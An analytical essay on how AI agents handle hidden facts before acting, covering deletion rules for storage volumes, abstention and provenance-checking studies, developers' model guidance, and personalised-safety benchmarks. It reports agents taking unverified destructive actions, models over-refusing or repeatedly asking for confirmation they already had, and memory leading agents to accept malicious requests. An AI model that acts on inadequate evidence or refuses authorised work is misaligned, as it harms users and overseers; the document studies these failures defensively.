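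If a ticket asks the agent to delete volume 17, the agent does so when the register lists the ticket's writer as the owner, the connection test is clear and a tested copy exists. Under the original wording, a cautious agent might have refused because its instructions didn't specify how much checking was enough. If the register lists a different team as the owner, the agent asks that team first, even though the agent's password would let it delete the volume without asking.

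In a more awkward case, the agent's permission depends on the same hidden fact as the harm. Suppose the owner wrote last month, "Clear out the staging volumes we no longer use," and is now away until Monday. The agent finds 40 volumes that carry the label, pass the connection test and have tested copies. The message gives permission to delete only unused volumes, so if one of the 40 is live, the owner never approved its deletion. Each volume has a 0.13% chance of being live, so there is about a 5% chance that at least one of them is.

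The message names no volumes, so under the rewritten rule it isn't an approval. The agent should prepare a list of all 40 and ask for one reply on Monday. The owner has already asked for the work and may reasonably find this irritating, but waiting costs only a weekend of storage fees. One question about 40 volumes is also better than 40 questions because, as OpenAI points out, people who must confirm trivial actions get into the habit of confirming everything. A company that finds the rule too strict should change the rule itself, for example to accept approvals for a defined class of volume, so that the agent doesn't have to decide which volumes an old message covers.

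### Three gaps and three responses

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian organise missing evidence in a similar way. They start from what they call compliance bias, the incentive for agents to proceed when they lack the information or permission to do so safely. They trace it partly to benchmarks that score only completed tasks. On these, an agent that guesses a record's identifier correctly scores as well as one that looked it up, while an agent that stops to ask may score nothing.

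Their alternative is informed abstention, a pause that blocks the next action, names what is missing and leads to a specific way of getting it. They distinguish three gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A detail that the tool needs | Ask for that detail | "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", in a company with two Sarahs |
| Verification | Confirmation of the current state, or that an earlier step worked | Run one limited check, then continue or hand over | A server that may not have restarted |
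| Authority | Explicit approval of a binding or high-impact step | State exactly what will happen and ask for approval | A $5,000 bonus that nobody has confirmed |

In the rule for storage volumes, the identifier closes a specification gap, the connection test and the tested copy close verification gaps, and the owner's approval closes an authority gap. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also want a record of every pause that includes the tool, the missing condition and the outcome. Without this record, an operator cannot tell whether an agent stopped for a good reason or crashed.

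The tests of the framework used simulated staff-records and server-management tasks, with models from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 144 scenarios, 120 were hazardous: something was missing, and the agent should have stopped. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything needed, and the agent should have gone ahead. Each of the seven models worked under three conditions. In the baseline, it was told to proceed efficiently and not to delay. In the second condition, it had a written policy to try to avoid guessing and to make sure that the user wanted sensitive operations. In the third, a program outside the model also checked each tool call for missing details or missing approval, and checked whether the action had taken effect.

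The table gives results for four of the models. The first figure in each cell is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, and the second is the share of authorised tasks it carried out.

| Model | Baseline | Written policy | Policy and outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
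| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Across all seven models, the version with outside checks blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and carried out 75–92% of authorised ones. The effects of the written policy varied by model. Under it, GPT-4o completed 1 of the 24 authorised tasks, down from 19, because it kept asking for confirmation that it already had. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.4-mini became safer and more useful under the policy.

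GPT-4o's collapse is probably the most instructive result for rule writers. The policy required the agent to make sure that the user wanted to proceed, but did not specify what would count as being sure.

The instructions in the third condition addressed this gap with an extra sentence telling the agent to go ahead if the user had already confirmed. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the recovery in usefulness came from the outside checks and how much from that sentence. Nobody tested the sentence without the checks, although doing so would have taken little work.

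The safety figures can overstate how often harm was prevented, because they count a warning that the agent could not confirm an action's effect as a block. In the paper's examples, this warning comes after the action, too late to prevent it if it is irreversible. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the missing 9–12.5% to scenarios in which the agent refused on its own without calling a tool. If that is right, those scenarios did no harm, and the figures also understate how often the agent avoided it.

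The sample is small too. The 144 scenarios are 24 written by people plus five paraphrases of each, which implies only four distinct situations in which the agent should have gone ahead. None of the seven models is among the strongest today, and the results cover only two kinds of work.

The approval check has a more basic limit when the hidden fact concerns permission. A second model reads the conversation and judges whether the user has explicitly approved the action, but not whether the user was entitled to approve it. Someone who confirms the deletion of another team's volume would pass the check, which is why the rewritten rule refers to the owner in the company's register. The researchers acknowledge that their framework favours explicit, documented approval, and that in some organisations approval is informal, disputed or given afterwards.

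### Tracing an action back to the request

Another way to catch unsupported actions is to trace each part of the action to its source. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) borrows this idea from database research, where provenance is the record of how a result came from its sources. The paper's program, ProvenanceGuard, examines an agent's proposed tool call in three stages and blocks it at the first failure.

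The first stage asks whether the tool suits the task. A user who asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel does not want it to send Daniel money. The second stage examines the values that the agent has filled in. Each of them must be derivable from something in the user's request, q, or the history of earlier actions and results, h:

for every parameter p with value v, there is evidence e in E(q, h) such that v can be derived from e

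The value does not have to appear word for word. If the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, a payment of $1,700 passes. Text the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.

The third stage checks whether a different action would have passed the first two. If the user wrote "handle it" about a payment request, paying and declining both fit the instruction, so the program blocks both until the user clarifies. The model that performs this stage does not see the proposed action, because seeing it might lead the model to justify it.

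She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt that asked a model whether the action was misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the user intended. They used 11 models as judges and two sets of recorded agent runs. The figures are averages over the 11 models:

| Measure | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, mostly vague or incomplete requests (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
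| Misaligned runs missed, office tasks (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs interrupted, mostly vague or incomplete requests (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, office tasks (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The gain on incomplete requests is very large. It held for all 11 models, and weaker ones did almost as well as stronger ones. On the WorkBench office tasks, ProvenanceGuard did not improve detection for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, but both models interrupted far fewer successful runs. GPT-5 missed 2.3% of misaligned runs with the single prompt and 7.4% with ProvenanceGuard, although the set is too small to establish that it really got worse.

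Misaligned runs made up 81% of the set with incomplete requests, but they should be much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose 1 run in 100 is misaligned and the error rates stay the same. In 10,000 runs, ProvenanceGuard would catch 98 of the 100 misaligned runs and interrupt about 1,440 aligned ones, or roughly 15 false alarms for each correct one. The single prompt would catch 56 and interrupt about 1,080, or roughly 19 false alarms for each correct one. The estimate for ProvenanceGuard is based on only 34 aligned runs, but with either method most interruptions would be false alarms.

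Provenance analysis checks an action against what the user asked for, which is not always enough to prevent harm. If a user writes "Delete volume 17, nobody uses it", the tool, the identifier and the interpretation all trace back to the request. The action passes every stage, and if the user is wrong, it destroys live data. The method is therefore good at closing specification gaps, but it leaves the state of the world and the user's authority to other checks. It also judges each action against the agent's own plan, so an action that fits a mistaken plan can pass. (The recorded runs contained no plans, and the researchers had GPT-5 reconstruct them.)

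### What developers tell their models to do

The companies that train the models also publish general guidance, which matters most when an operator has written no rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date its principles for agents to September 2025, and the October 2025 Model Spec sets them out in detail. The agent and the user should agree on a scope that covers the goals the agent may pursue, acceptable side effects and when it must pause. The agent may not leave that scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Within the scope, it should prefer reversible actions, and make backups or do trial runs before irreversible ones. In one example, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead.

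The 2025 version's guidance on asking questions gives much the same order as the calculation for the storage volume. The model should first look for missing information in context and trusted sources, ask the user only if it is still uncertain, and weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of the question. By default, it should avoid stating its uncertainty as a percentage, so an operator who wants to enforce a numerical risk limit will have to get the numbers elsewhere.

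The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version reorganises the guidance around five values, one of which is minimising harm. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and that a new subsection covers how memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the earlier guidance on side effects probably still reflects OpenAI's approach fairly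 well. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in hard cases.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls for caution because Claude often sees only part of a situation, may be unable to verify what it reads or consult a colleague, and may be the target of deliberate deception. When in doubt, Claude should raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action on its own. Because waiting for people slows long tasks, the constitution also advises Claude to find ways to ask questions while continuing to work, and to save its pauses for just before destructive actions, when confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

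Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is the most direct about unfinished work. It requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document, chiefly about keeping people in control, that is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. Anthropic similarly would rather Claude report that it cannot see how to do a task than subvert a safeguard. An agent needs this permission to fail when, for example, it cannot reach the owner of a volume. It must be able to end its run with the volume still there, without treating that as a problem to solve.

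All three companies' guidance would support asking about the 40 volumes. But guidance written for millions of users cannot specify that a connection test stays valid for 15 minutes, or whose approval counts at a particular company, so a rule is still necessary.

### Fixed rules and judgment

A rule like the one for storage volumes protects only against the hidden facts that its author thought of. Suppose a program reads volume 17 once a quarter to prepare the company's accounts. The connection test finds no connection because the program is not running, the owner has forgotten about the program and approves the deletion, and a copy of the volume exists. The agent deletes the volume, following the rule exactly, and the next month the program cannot prepare the accounts.

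An agent with good judgment might have noticed a folder called "quarterly accounts" and asked about it. Anthropic's constitution generally favours judgment over strict rules because rules cannot cover every situation. It makes an exception where mistakes are serious enough for predictability to matter, or where there is reason to doubt the agent's judgment. Deleting data seems to meet both conditions. Given the same loosely worded policy, the seven models that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested carried out between 4% and 83% of authorised tasks. An operator who relied on judgment would have had to test each model to find out how it applied the policy.

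Rules and judgment can work together if the agent can use its judgment to stop actions the rules permit, but not to allow actions they forbid. The agent then asks about the quarterly accounts even though every condition in the table is met, and it cannot proceed without a required approval just because the volume looks abandoned. Its errors of judgment mostly cause delays, as long as waiting does little harm.

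Some lines of a rule also protect against harm from facts that nobody listed. The connection test helps only if the danger comes from a current connection, but a tested copy limits the damage whatever caused the mistake. The accounts program would still fail, but somebody would restore the volume, and the loss would be closer to 20 than to 1,000 in the units used earlier. If an operator can enforce only one line outside the model, the recoverability requirement is a strong candidate.

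Each requirement added to a rule after an incident gives the agent another reason to stop. If each piece of evidence is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, an agent that needs four pieces can proceed with 81% of legitimate deletions, and one that needs ten can proceed with only 60%. Writing a full rule for every tool also takes a lot of work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think a small team could do it for a limited set of tools, but they expect the burden to become a governance problem for deployments with hundreds. Where no specific rule applies, a fallback can require the agent to get approval before it changes or removes anything it did not create.

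Any such rule is hardest to apply when waiting does harm. If malicious software is spreading from volume 17 at three in the morning and the owner is asleep, "no reply means no approval" preserves the volume but lets the software keep spreading. Leaving the decision to the agent would bring back the risk that the rule was meant to remove, since an intruder who wants the data gone could stage an emergency. The operator can prepare for this by naming someone on duty who may approve a deletion in the owner's place, and by giving the agent standing permission to take a reversible step, such as disconnecting the volume from the network. That would stop the software from spreading and leave the data where it is.

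## When the hidden fact is about the user

Whether an AI model's reply does harm can depend on the user's health, age, intent, profession or circumstances, and the model often has only a short message to go on. A company can keep a register of who owns each storage volume and require an agent to check it, but no such register exists for users. However, the user usually knows the hidden fact, and the model can draw on that knowledge.

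### One reply for everyone who sends the same message

If 10,000 people send the same message in the same context, the model has the same evidence about each of them, so it forms the same belief each time and cannot give one reply to the ill and another to the healthy. Randomness may vary the wording, but the variation is unrelated to who is ill. Choosing a reply is in effect choosing a policy for everyone who sends that message. The belief b(s) is then the share of those people in state s, such as "has kidney disease", and the probability of harm multiplied by the number of people gives the expected number harmed.

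Because Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message in that context, and to consider which way of responding would be best overall. Claude should decline some requests even if only one asker in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to hurt people, because the danger is so great. It can answer other requests even if most of the people asking mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large.

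*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) evaluated one sensitive question across 1,000 user profiles and found that the safety scores varied widely. In the paper's illustration, a sympathetic reply comforts one user but contributes to the death of another, who was already suicidal.

The context matters because it changes who is likely to be asking. Most people who ask about painkillers in a general chat app have healthy kidneys. In an app for dialysis patients, almost everyone who asks has kidney disease, so a reply that is reasonable in the general app would be reckless there.

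### The painkiller example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the maximum daily dose of a common anti-inflammatory painkiller, which is safe for most adults but can damage diseased kidneys. Of these people, 300 have kidney disease and do not mention it; 200 know they have it and 100 do not. Anyone with kidney disease who is told the dose has a 10% chance of taking that much and being harmed, unless they are also given a warning and follow it.

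The model could reply in four ways:

- A plain answer gives the figure and nothing else.
- A conditional answer gives the figure and warns people with kidney disease not to take the drug without asking a doctor. Of those who know about their disease, 90% follow the warning.
- A question first asks whether the user has kidney disease. One person in five leaves without replying, and the rest answer truthfully, as far as they know.
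- A refusal tells everyone to ask a doctor.

Half of the people who leave without an answer find the figure somewhere else, with no warning attached.

| Reply | People with kidney disease who get the figure and follow no warning | Harmed | Left without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 300 | 30 | 0 |
| Conditional answer | 120 | 12 | 0 |
| Question first | 110 | 11 | 2,000 |
| Refusal | 150 | 15 | 10,000 |

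The conditional answer prevents 18 of the 30 harms and still serves everybody. It leaves the decision to the person who knows the hidden fact. Users who know they have the disease can see that the warning applies to them, so the model doesn't need to identify them.

Refusing harms more people than the conditional answer and leaves more without help, but the difference in harm depends on how many people find the figure elsewhere. If fewer than 40% of them did, refusing would harm fewer people, although it would still leave all 10,000 without help.

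Asking first harms one person fewer than the conditional answer, but 2,000 people leave without an answer. Asking first has a larger advantage if people tend to skip warnings. If only half of those who know about their disease followed the warning, the conditional answer would harm 20 people, compared with 11 for asking first. Whether preventing nine harms is worth leaving 2,000 people without an answer depends on how serious the harms are.

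Of the 12 people still harmed after a conditional answer, 10 are among the 100 who do not know that they are ill. Asking them about kidney disease would not help either. But many people with undiagnosed kidney disease know that they have diabetes or high blood pressure, so the warning could mention those conditions instead. If that warning reached half of the 100, the number harmed would fall from 12 to 7. The warning would also send some people with healthy kidneys to a doctor unnecessarily.

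A requirement for dosing questions could therefore be: "A reply that gives a dose must also name the common conditions that make the dose unsafe, in words that people with those conditions would recognise." A tester can check this without knowing anything about the user.

A conditional answer is harder to give when an agent acts for the user, because an agent ordering the painkiller from an online pharmacy either places the order or does not. It can get much the same effect as a conditional answer by filling the basket, showing the warning and leaving the user to confirm the order.

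### When a conditional answer fails

A conditional answer prevents harm only if the person reading it knows the fact, wants to avoid the harm and can act on the warning. A hostile user doesn't want to avoid the harm, so a warning such as "Do not use this to poison anyone" leaves the decision to the poisoner, and the victim never sees it. If the harm would be severe, the reply must be acceptable even if the user is hostile.

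A user in crisis may know the hidden fact but be unable to act on it safely. A warning about high doses does not protect someone who asks for a maximum dose while thinking about suicide. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a user who has lost a job, cannot pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The user never mentions self-harm, but the recommended reply expresses concern and offers crisis support instead of naming shops. Most people who ask only where to buy rope just need rope, but people who send the longer message are probably much more likely to be in danger. Those who do just need rope lose very little by the delay.

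Sometimes only the conversation as a whole gives such a signal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that use conversations of this kind about self-harm and violence. OpenAI ran them with and without a separate system that combines safety signals from different conversations, and reports significant gains for the new model on every set.

### Claims that the model cannot verify

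OpenAI tells its models never to decide whether to refuse by asking users about their intent. This seems reasonable under Bayes' rule, because a hostile user can give the same innocent answer as everyone else, so the answer barely changes the probability that the user is hostile. Asking about kidney disease is more informative because people who have it gain little by hiding it.

A claim that users volunteer can still be good evidence. Suppose that 10% of the people who ask about the toxic dose of a drug are clinicians. If 60% of the clinicians mention their job and 2% of the non-clinicians falsely claim to be clinicians, the claim raises the probability that the user is a clinician from 10% to 77%. But giving fuller answers to people who make the claim will weaken it as evidence if word gets around, because more people will make it falsely. If 20% of the non-clinicians did, the claim would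 raise the probability to only 25%.

The harm a false claim would cause should affect how likely the claim must be before the agent helps, but not the agent's estimate of that likelihood. The threshold works as it did for deleting a storage volume, with g now the value of helping a real clinician and L the harm of helping an impostor. When L is twice g, the claim must be more than 67% likely to be true, so an estimate of 77% is enough. When L is 100 times g, it must be more than 99% likely, and the agent needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as an operator's verification of its users' medical licences.

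The same reasoning favours accepting claims that call for more caution. Few adults have a reason to pretend to be 15, and treating an adult as a teenager usually does little harm. OpenAI applies stricter limits to GPT-6 Astra's replies on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content when a user is "known or predicted" to be under 18.

Too much suspicion can also do harm. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal in only ten of them (1.6%), mostly for questions about psychiatric medication and requests about patient care written in a clinician's voice. Such refusals can leave professionals without help on questions that are part of their work.

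### Safe completions

Developers have usually trained models to either refuse a request or answer it in full, depending on the intent it suggests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this approach can be brittle. They asked OpenAI's o3 model twice for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model gave full instructions when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

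Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the reply instead of the user's guessed intent. It has two main stages. First, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a "safe completion" that stays general, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Then, in reinforcement learning, each reply gets a score for safety, s, and one for helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

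r = h × s

A reply that seriously breaks the safety policy gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe reply can get a high reward either by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. In the fireworks case, GPT-5 withheld the technical values and pointed the user to safety standards and licensed professionals.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of the training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. Human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 real prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

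| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The controlled comparison is the better evidence, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. It shows a large gain in helpfulness and a small one in safety. On a larger set of about 9,000 prompts, with replies graded by a model, safe-completion training made replies safer when intent was unclear and left them about as safe otherwise, with a slight decline on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The mistakes also tended to be less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

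The method suits hidden intent because the reply must be acceptable whoever is asking. The drawback is that the licensed fireworks technician doesn't get the numbers. Intent still matters, because the policy requires a refusal when a user clearly states a wish to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

The reward formula also lets a model trade some safety for helpfulness. A fully helpful reply with a safety score of 0.7 earns 0.7, while a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.5 earns 0.5. Training would favour the first, so the formula works more like a penalty on risk than a cap. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the boundary between refusing and complying, but makes refusals more useful by adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

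How well the method handles the painkiller question depends on how it defines an unsafe reply. The prompts in these tests concerned wrongdoing, erotic content, hate and private information. Giving the correct maximum dose breaks no rule on those topics, but a plain answer would still harm 30 people in the example.

### Replies with and without the user's background

Some researchers instead test whether a reply is safe for a particular person. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025) introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios about matters such as health, money and relationships. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. Each scenario has a question and a profile of up to ten attributes, including age, profession, health and emotional state. Six models answered every question with and without the profile. GPT-4o then graded each reply from 1 to 5, always with the profile in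 view. On a sample of 350 cases, its grades correlated closely with those of human annotators (r = 0.92).

With the profile, the average score rose from 2.79 to 4.00. A separate test on 1,000 scenarios provided one user attribute at a time. Replies averaged 3.12 with no attributes, 3.97 with the user's mental health, 3.90 with their emotional state, and only 3.43 with their age or profession.

Wu and colleagues also built an agent, RAISE, that chooses what to ask. Before the agent is deployed, a planner uses a tree search similar to POMCP's to look for good sequences of questions for many sample requests. When a new request arrives, the agent follows the sequence from a similar case. After each answer, the model judges whether it has enough information to reply safely. If not, the agent asks the next question.

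| Version | Average score over six models | Questions per user |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 2.86 | 0 |
| Questions until the model judges that it knows enough | 3.56 | 2.5 |
| The same, with planned questions | 3.77 | 2.7 |

About three-quarters of the gain came from asking questions at all, and the rest from planning them.

Each score averages a reply's sensitivity to risk, its empathy and its fit to the user, so it does not measure harm prevented. A model that has read the profile also has an obvious advantage on fit. The models are old, and GPT-4o graded its own replies along with the others'. The researchers acknowledge that they treat every question as equally burdensome, although most people would much rather give their age than their history of self-harm.

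*CASTLE* (2026), a later benchmark of safety for students, supports the general finding. All six models selected for a comparison gave safer replies when they had a student's profile. But *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless memories can make models less safe. An agent with memory accepted malicious requests that a stateless agent refused. In one example, an agent that remembered a user's hiking trips treated a harmful request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions. People who hike can also start fires deliberately, so the memory should hardly have changed the agent's belief about this user's intent.

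*PSG-Agent* (2025) applies user-specific safety to agents that take actions. It is a separate guardrail that evaluates an agent's behaviour in light of the user's profile and the current situation, and it keeps monitoring throughout the conversation. An operator could add it to an existing agent without retraining, but it needs access to the user's profile.

### Current results on health questions

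OpenAI's benchmark HealthBench tests, among other things, whether a model asks for missing information. According to *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026), it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians. Few of the questions resemble the painkiller example. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) classified 3,692 HealthBench questions and found that 170, just under 5%, were about dosing.

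OpenAI reported these scores in September 2026, out of 100 and adjusted for the length of the replies:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI thinks the original test is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise, and recommends the Professional version, which covers clinicians' work. That makes sense for measuring general progress, but clinicians are more likely than patients to know which facts matter and mention them.

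These totals combine seeking context with many other skills. *MedPsy* (2026) gives separate scores for a four-billion-parameter medical model. The model scored 71.7 on seeking context, below its overall score of 74.0 and well below its 81.7 on emergency referrals. These scores are not comparable with OpenAI's because a different model graded the answers.

OpenAI also asked physicians to compare its models' replies with replies that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant failed less often than the older models or the physicians to seek needed context. This is encouraging, although physicians usually work with a patient and a medical record in front of them, and rarely write a single reply to a stranger.

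Longer replies can satisfy more of the criteria, so OpenAI adjusts scores for length. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), a medical model whose replies averaged about 4,100 characters lost roughly 16 points to this adjustment on HealthBench Hard and fell behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would favour a reply that lists every possible warning, even if a user could easily miss the one that matters to them.

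Flathers and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 each scored slightly worse on mental health than the previous model from the same company. Response length may also explain part of this surprising result. On the full HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scores lower than GPT-5.5 before the length adjustment (55.6 versus 58.4) and slightly higher after it.

An overall score can also hide dangerous omissions. *WHBench* (2026) tested models on women's health and counted replies that contained an unsafe statement or left out something essential for safety. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since replaced, scored 72.1% and 66.8% overall, but 12.8% of Claude Opus 4.6's replies and 47.5% of GPT-5.4's had such a failure. For a requirement about hidden illness, these failure rates are more useful than the overall scores.

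### The costs of asking

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI. If each of them spent ten seconds answering one extra question, that would add up to about 73 years of their time every week. A delay can also be dangerous. An agent should tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance before it asks any questions about their medical history.

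*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) offers a good way to limit the number of questions. Before grading a model, the examiner separates essential questions from merely useful ones. Useful questions cannot make up for a missing essential one, and an essential question asked too late to inform the decision earns a low score. In the painkiller example, asking about kidney disease might be essential, while asking about the reason for the pain might be merely useful. This sorting serves the same purpose as the value-of-information calculation but relies on a clinician's judgement.

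Asking the user a question also collects private information. Someone who only wants to know a dose may have to reveal an illness to a company, on a device that an employer or a relative can read. The conditional answer avoids this because the user can apply the warning without telling anyone. If the agent has to ask, it can cover several conditions in one question, such as "Do any of these apply to you?", so that a "yes" reveals less.

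An operator can ask users fewer questions by keeping a profile or inferring the facts, but the problems this causes are harder for users to see than the burden of answering questions. *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, warns that an agent that infers too much may misuse private context or go beyond what the user intended. Inferences are also often wrong about uncommon traits. If 3% of users have kidney disease and a system detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, nearly two-thirds of the people it flags have healthy kidneys. These users may never find out why they get different replies, whereas a question would let them correct the mistake.

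A model can be paternalistic even when its belief about the user is right. Some people with kidney disease take the painkiller on a doctor's advice, knowing the risk. If the model withholds the dose until they justify themselves, it takes over a decision that belongs to them. A conditional answer leaves the decision to them, which is reasonable when the user is a competent adult and only they are at risk. When a parent asks about a dose for a child, the child bears the risk, so the model has more reason to insist on knowing the child's age and weight before it gives a figure.

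## Testing agents on missing information

A tester can decide whether a simulated user has kidney disease, whereas an operator usually cannot look this up for a real user. Because the tester sets the hidden fact, the tester knows whether an action did harm. The tester can also change the fact and run the same agent again.

### Building a paired test

In the storage volume example, the tester sets up two copies of a company's systems in a sandbox. A ticket in each copy asks the agent to delete volume 17, which has the same name, size and "staging" label in both. In only one copy, a program that serves customers reads from the volume. The two tasks form a paired test because the agent should abstain in that copy and delete the volume in the other.

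At the start, the agent sees the same things in both copies. An agent that never checks, and deletes with probability a, gets both tasks right with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25%. An agent that always deletes or always abstains never gets both right. The tester can also look for flaws in the test by comparing how often the agent deletes in each copy before it has checked anything that differs. These rates should be equal. If the rate is lower in the live copy, something in the setup, such as a file date, is revealing which copy is live.

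The agent needs some way to discover the missing fact, such as a connection test or an owner who answers questions. It also helps to run each pair of cases with the fact given to the agent, because otherwise a tester could mistake an agent that deletes volumes it knows to be live for one that merely fails to check. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) first gives the agent complete evidence to establish that it can finish the permissible task and avoid the prohibited action when it has the facts. Later runs withhold some of the evidence but let the agent recover it. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it obtains the missing evidence, holds back in the prohibited case and finishes the task in the permissible one. Agents that obtained the evidence did not always act on it correctly.

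Testers also have to decide which facts to hide. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents get the facts they need from people, sorts hidden information by the reason the records lack it:

- Nobody ever wrote it down.
- An accident has just happened.
- It arrived after someone made the records.
- A system update has not reached the records yet.
- Somebody made a mistake in the records.

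Each of these could mean that volume 17 is in use. For example, a colleague may have started using it this morning, or the register may list the wrong owner. The benchmark also pairs some hidden facts with a twin, which is a fact of the same form about a different object. If a twin makes no difference to the task, a tester could use it to detect agents that ask about everything.

### Scoring harm and evidence separately

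A tester judging a belief-based requirement needs a log of what the agent looked at before it acted and a standard for adequate evidence, set in advance. For the volume, the standard could be a clear connection test from the last 15 minutes. The tester can then sort each deletion into one of four cells by whether it did harm and whether the evidence was adequate. The table shows the results for the three agents that each handled 8,300 volumes labelled "staging".

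| Agent | Harm, adequate evidence | Harm, inadequate evidence | No harm, adequate evidence | No harm, inadequate evidence | Not deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes without checking | 0 | 200 | 0 | 8,100 | 0 |
| Checks, then deletes anyway | 10 | 190 | 7,695 | 405 | 0 |
| Deletes only after a clear check | 10 | 0 | 7,695 | 0 | 595 |

The cells need different fixes. If the agent acted on adequate evidence and still caused harm, the check misses too many live volumes or the standard is too low, and retraining the agent would not help. If the agent caused harm by acting on inadequate evidence, it broke the requirement.

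Deleting a volume on inadequate evidence breaks the requirement even if it causes no harm, and these harmless failures are often the easiest to measure because they are common. If a tester gave 50 randomly chosen volumes to the agent that never checks, there would be a 30% chance of seeing no harm. But the agent would delete all 50 without checking, so the problem would be obvious.

Runs without a deletion need their own count, divided into those where the agent asked, handed over or simply stopped.

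Failure to check the relevant record explains more of an agent's mistakes in some tasks than in others. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) scores whether agents opened the decisive record before acting. In tasks where a request matched more than one record, agents that had not opened the decisive one acted wrongly 54.7 percentage points more often than agents in runs that showed it to them. For a second family of tasks, the researchers had fixed a prediction of at least 30 points before the first run, but the gap was only 5.8. A tool that makes agents open the right record would probably help a lot with the first kind of task and much less with the second.

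### AgentAbstain

AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, applies paired testing to everyday computer work such as booking travel, managing files and sending payments. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Language models wrote the environments and the tasks. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94–98% of them as well designed.

The two tasks in a pair differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. This change is the trigger, the reason the agent should abstain. There are eight kinds, and the last column gives the share of pairs that the tested models got fully right, averaged over all 17 models:

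| Trigger | When the agent can notice it | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence, such as two sources that give different dates | During the task | 28% |
| Conflicting constraints in the request | Before acting | 33% |
| An action with very high stakes | Before acting | 36% |
| An ambiguous action | Before acting | 39% |
| A missing detail | Before acting | 51% |
| A risk that emerges partway through | During the task | 55% |
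| A tool that fails | During the task | 56% |
| No tool that can do the job | Before acting | 67% |

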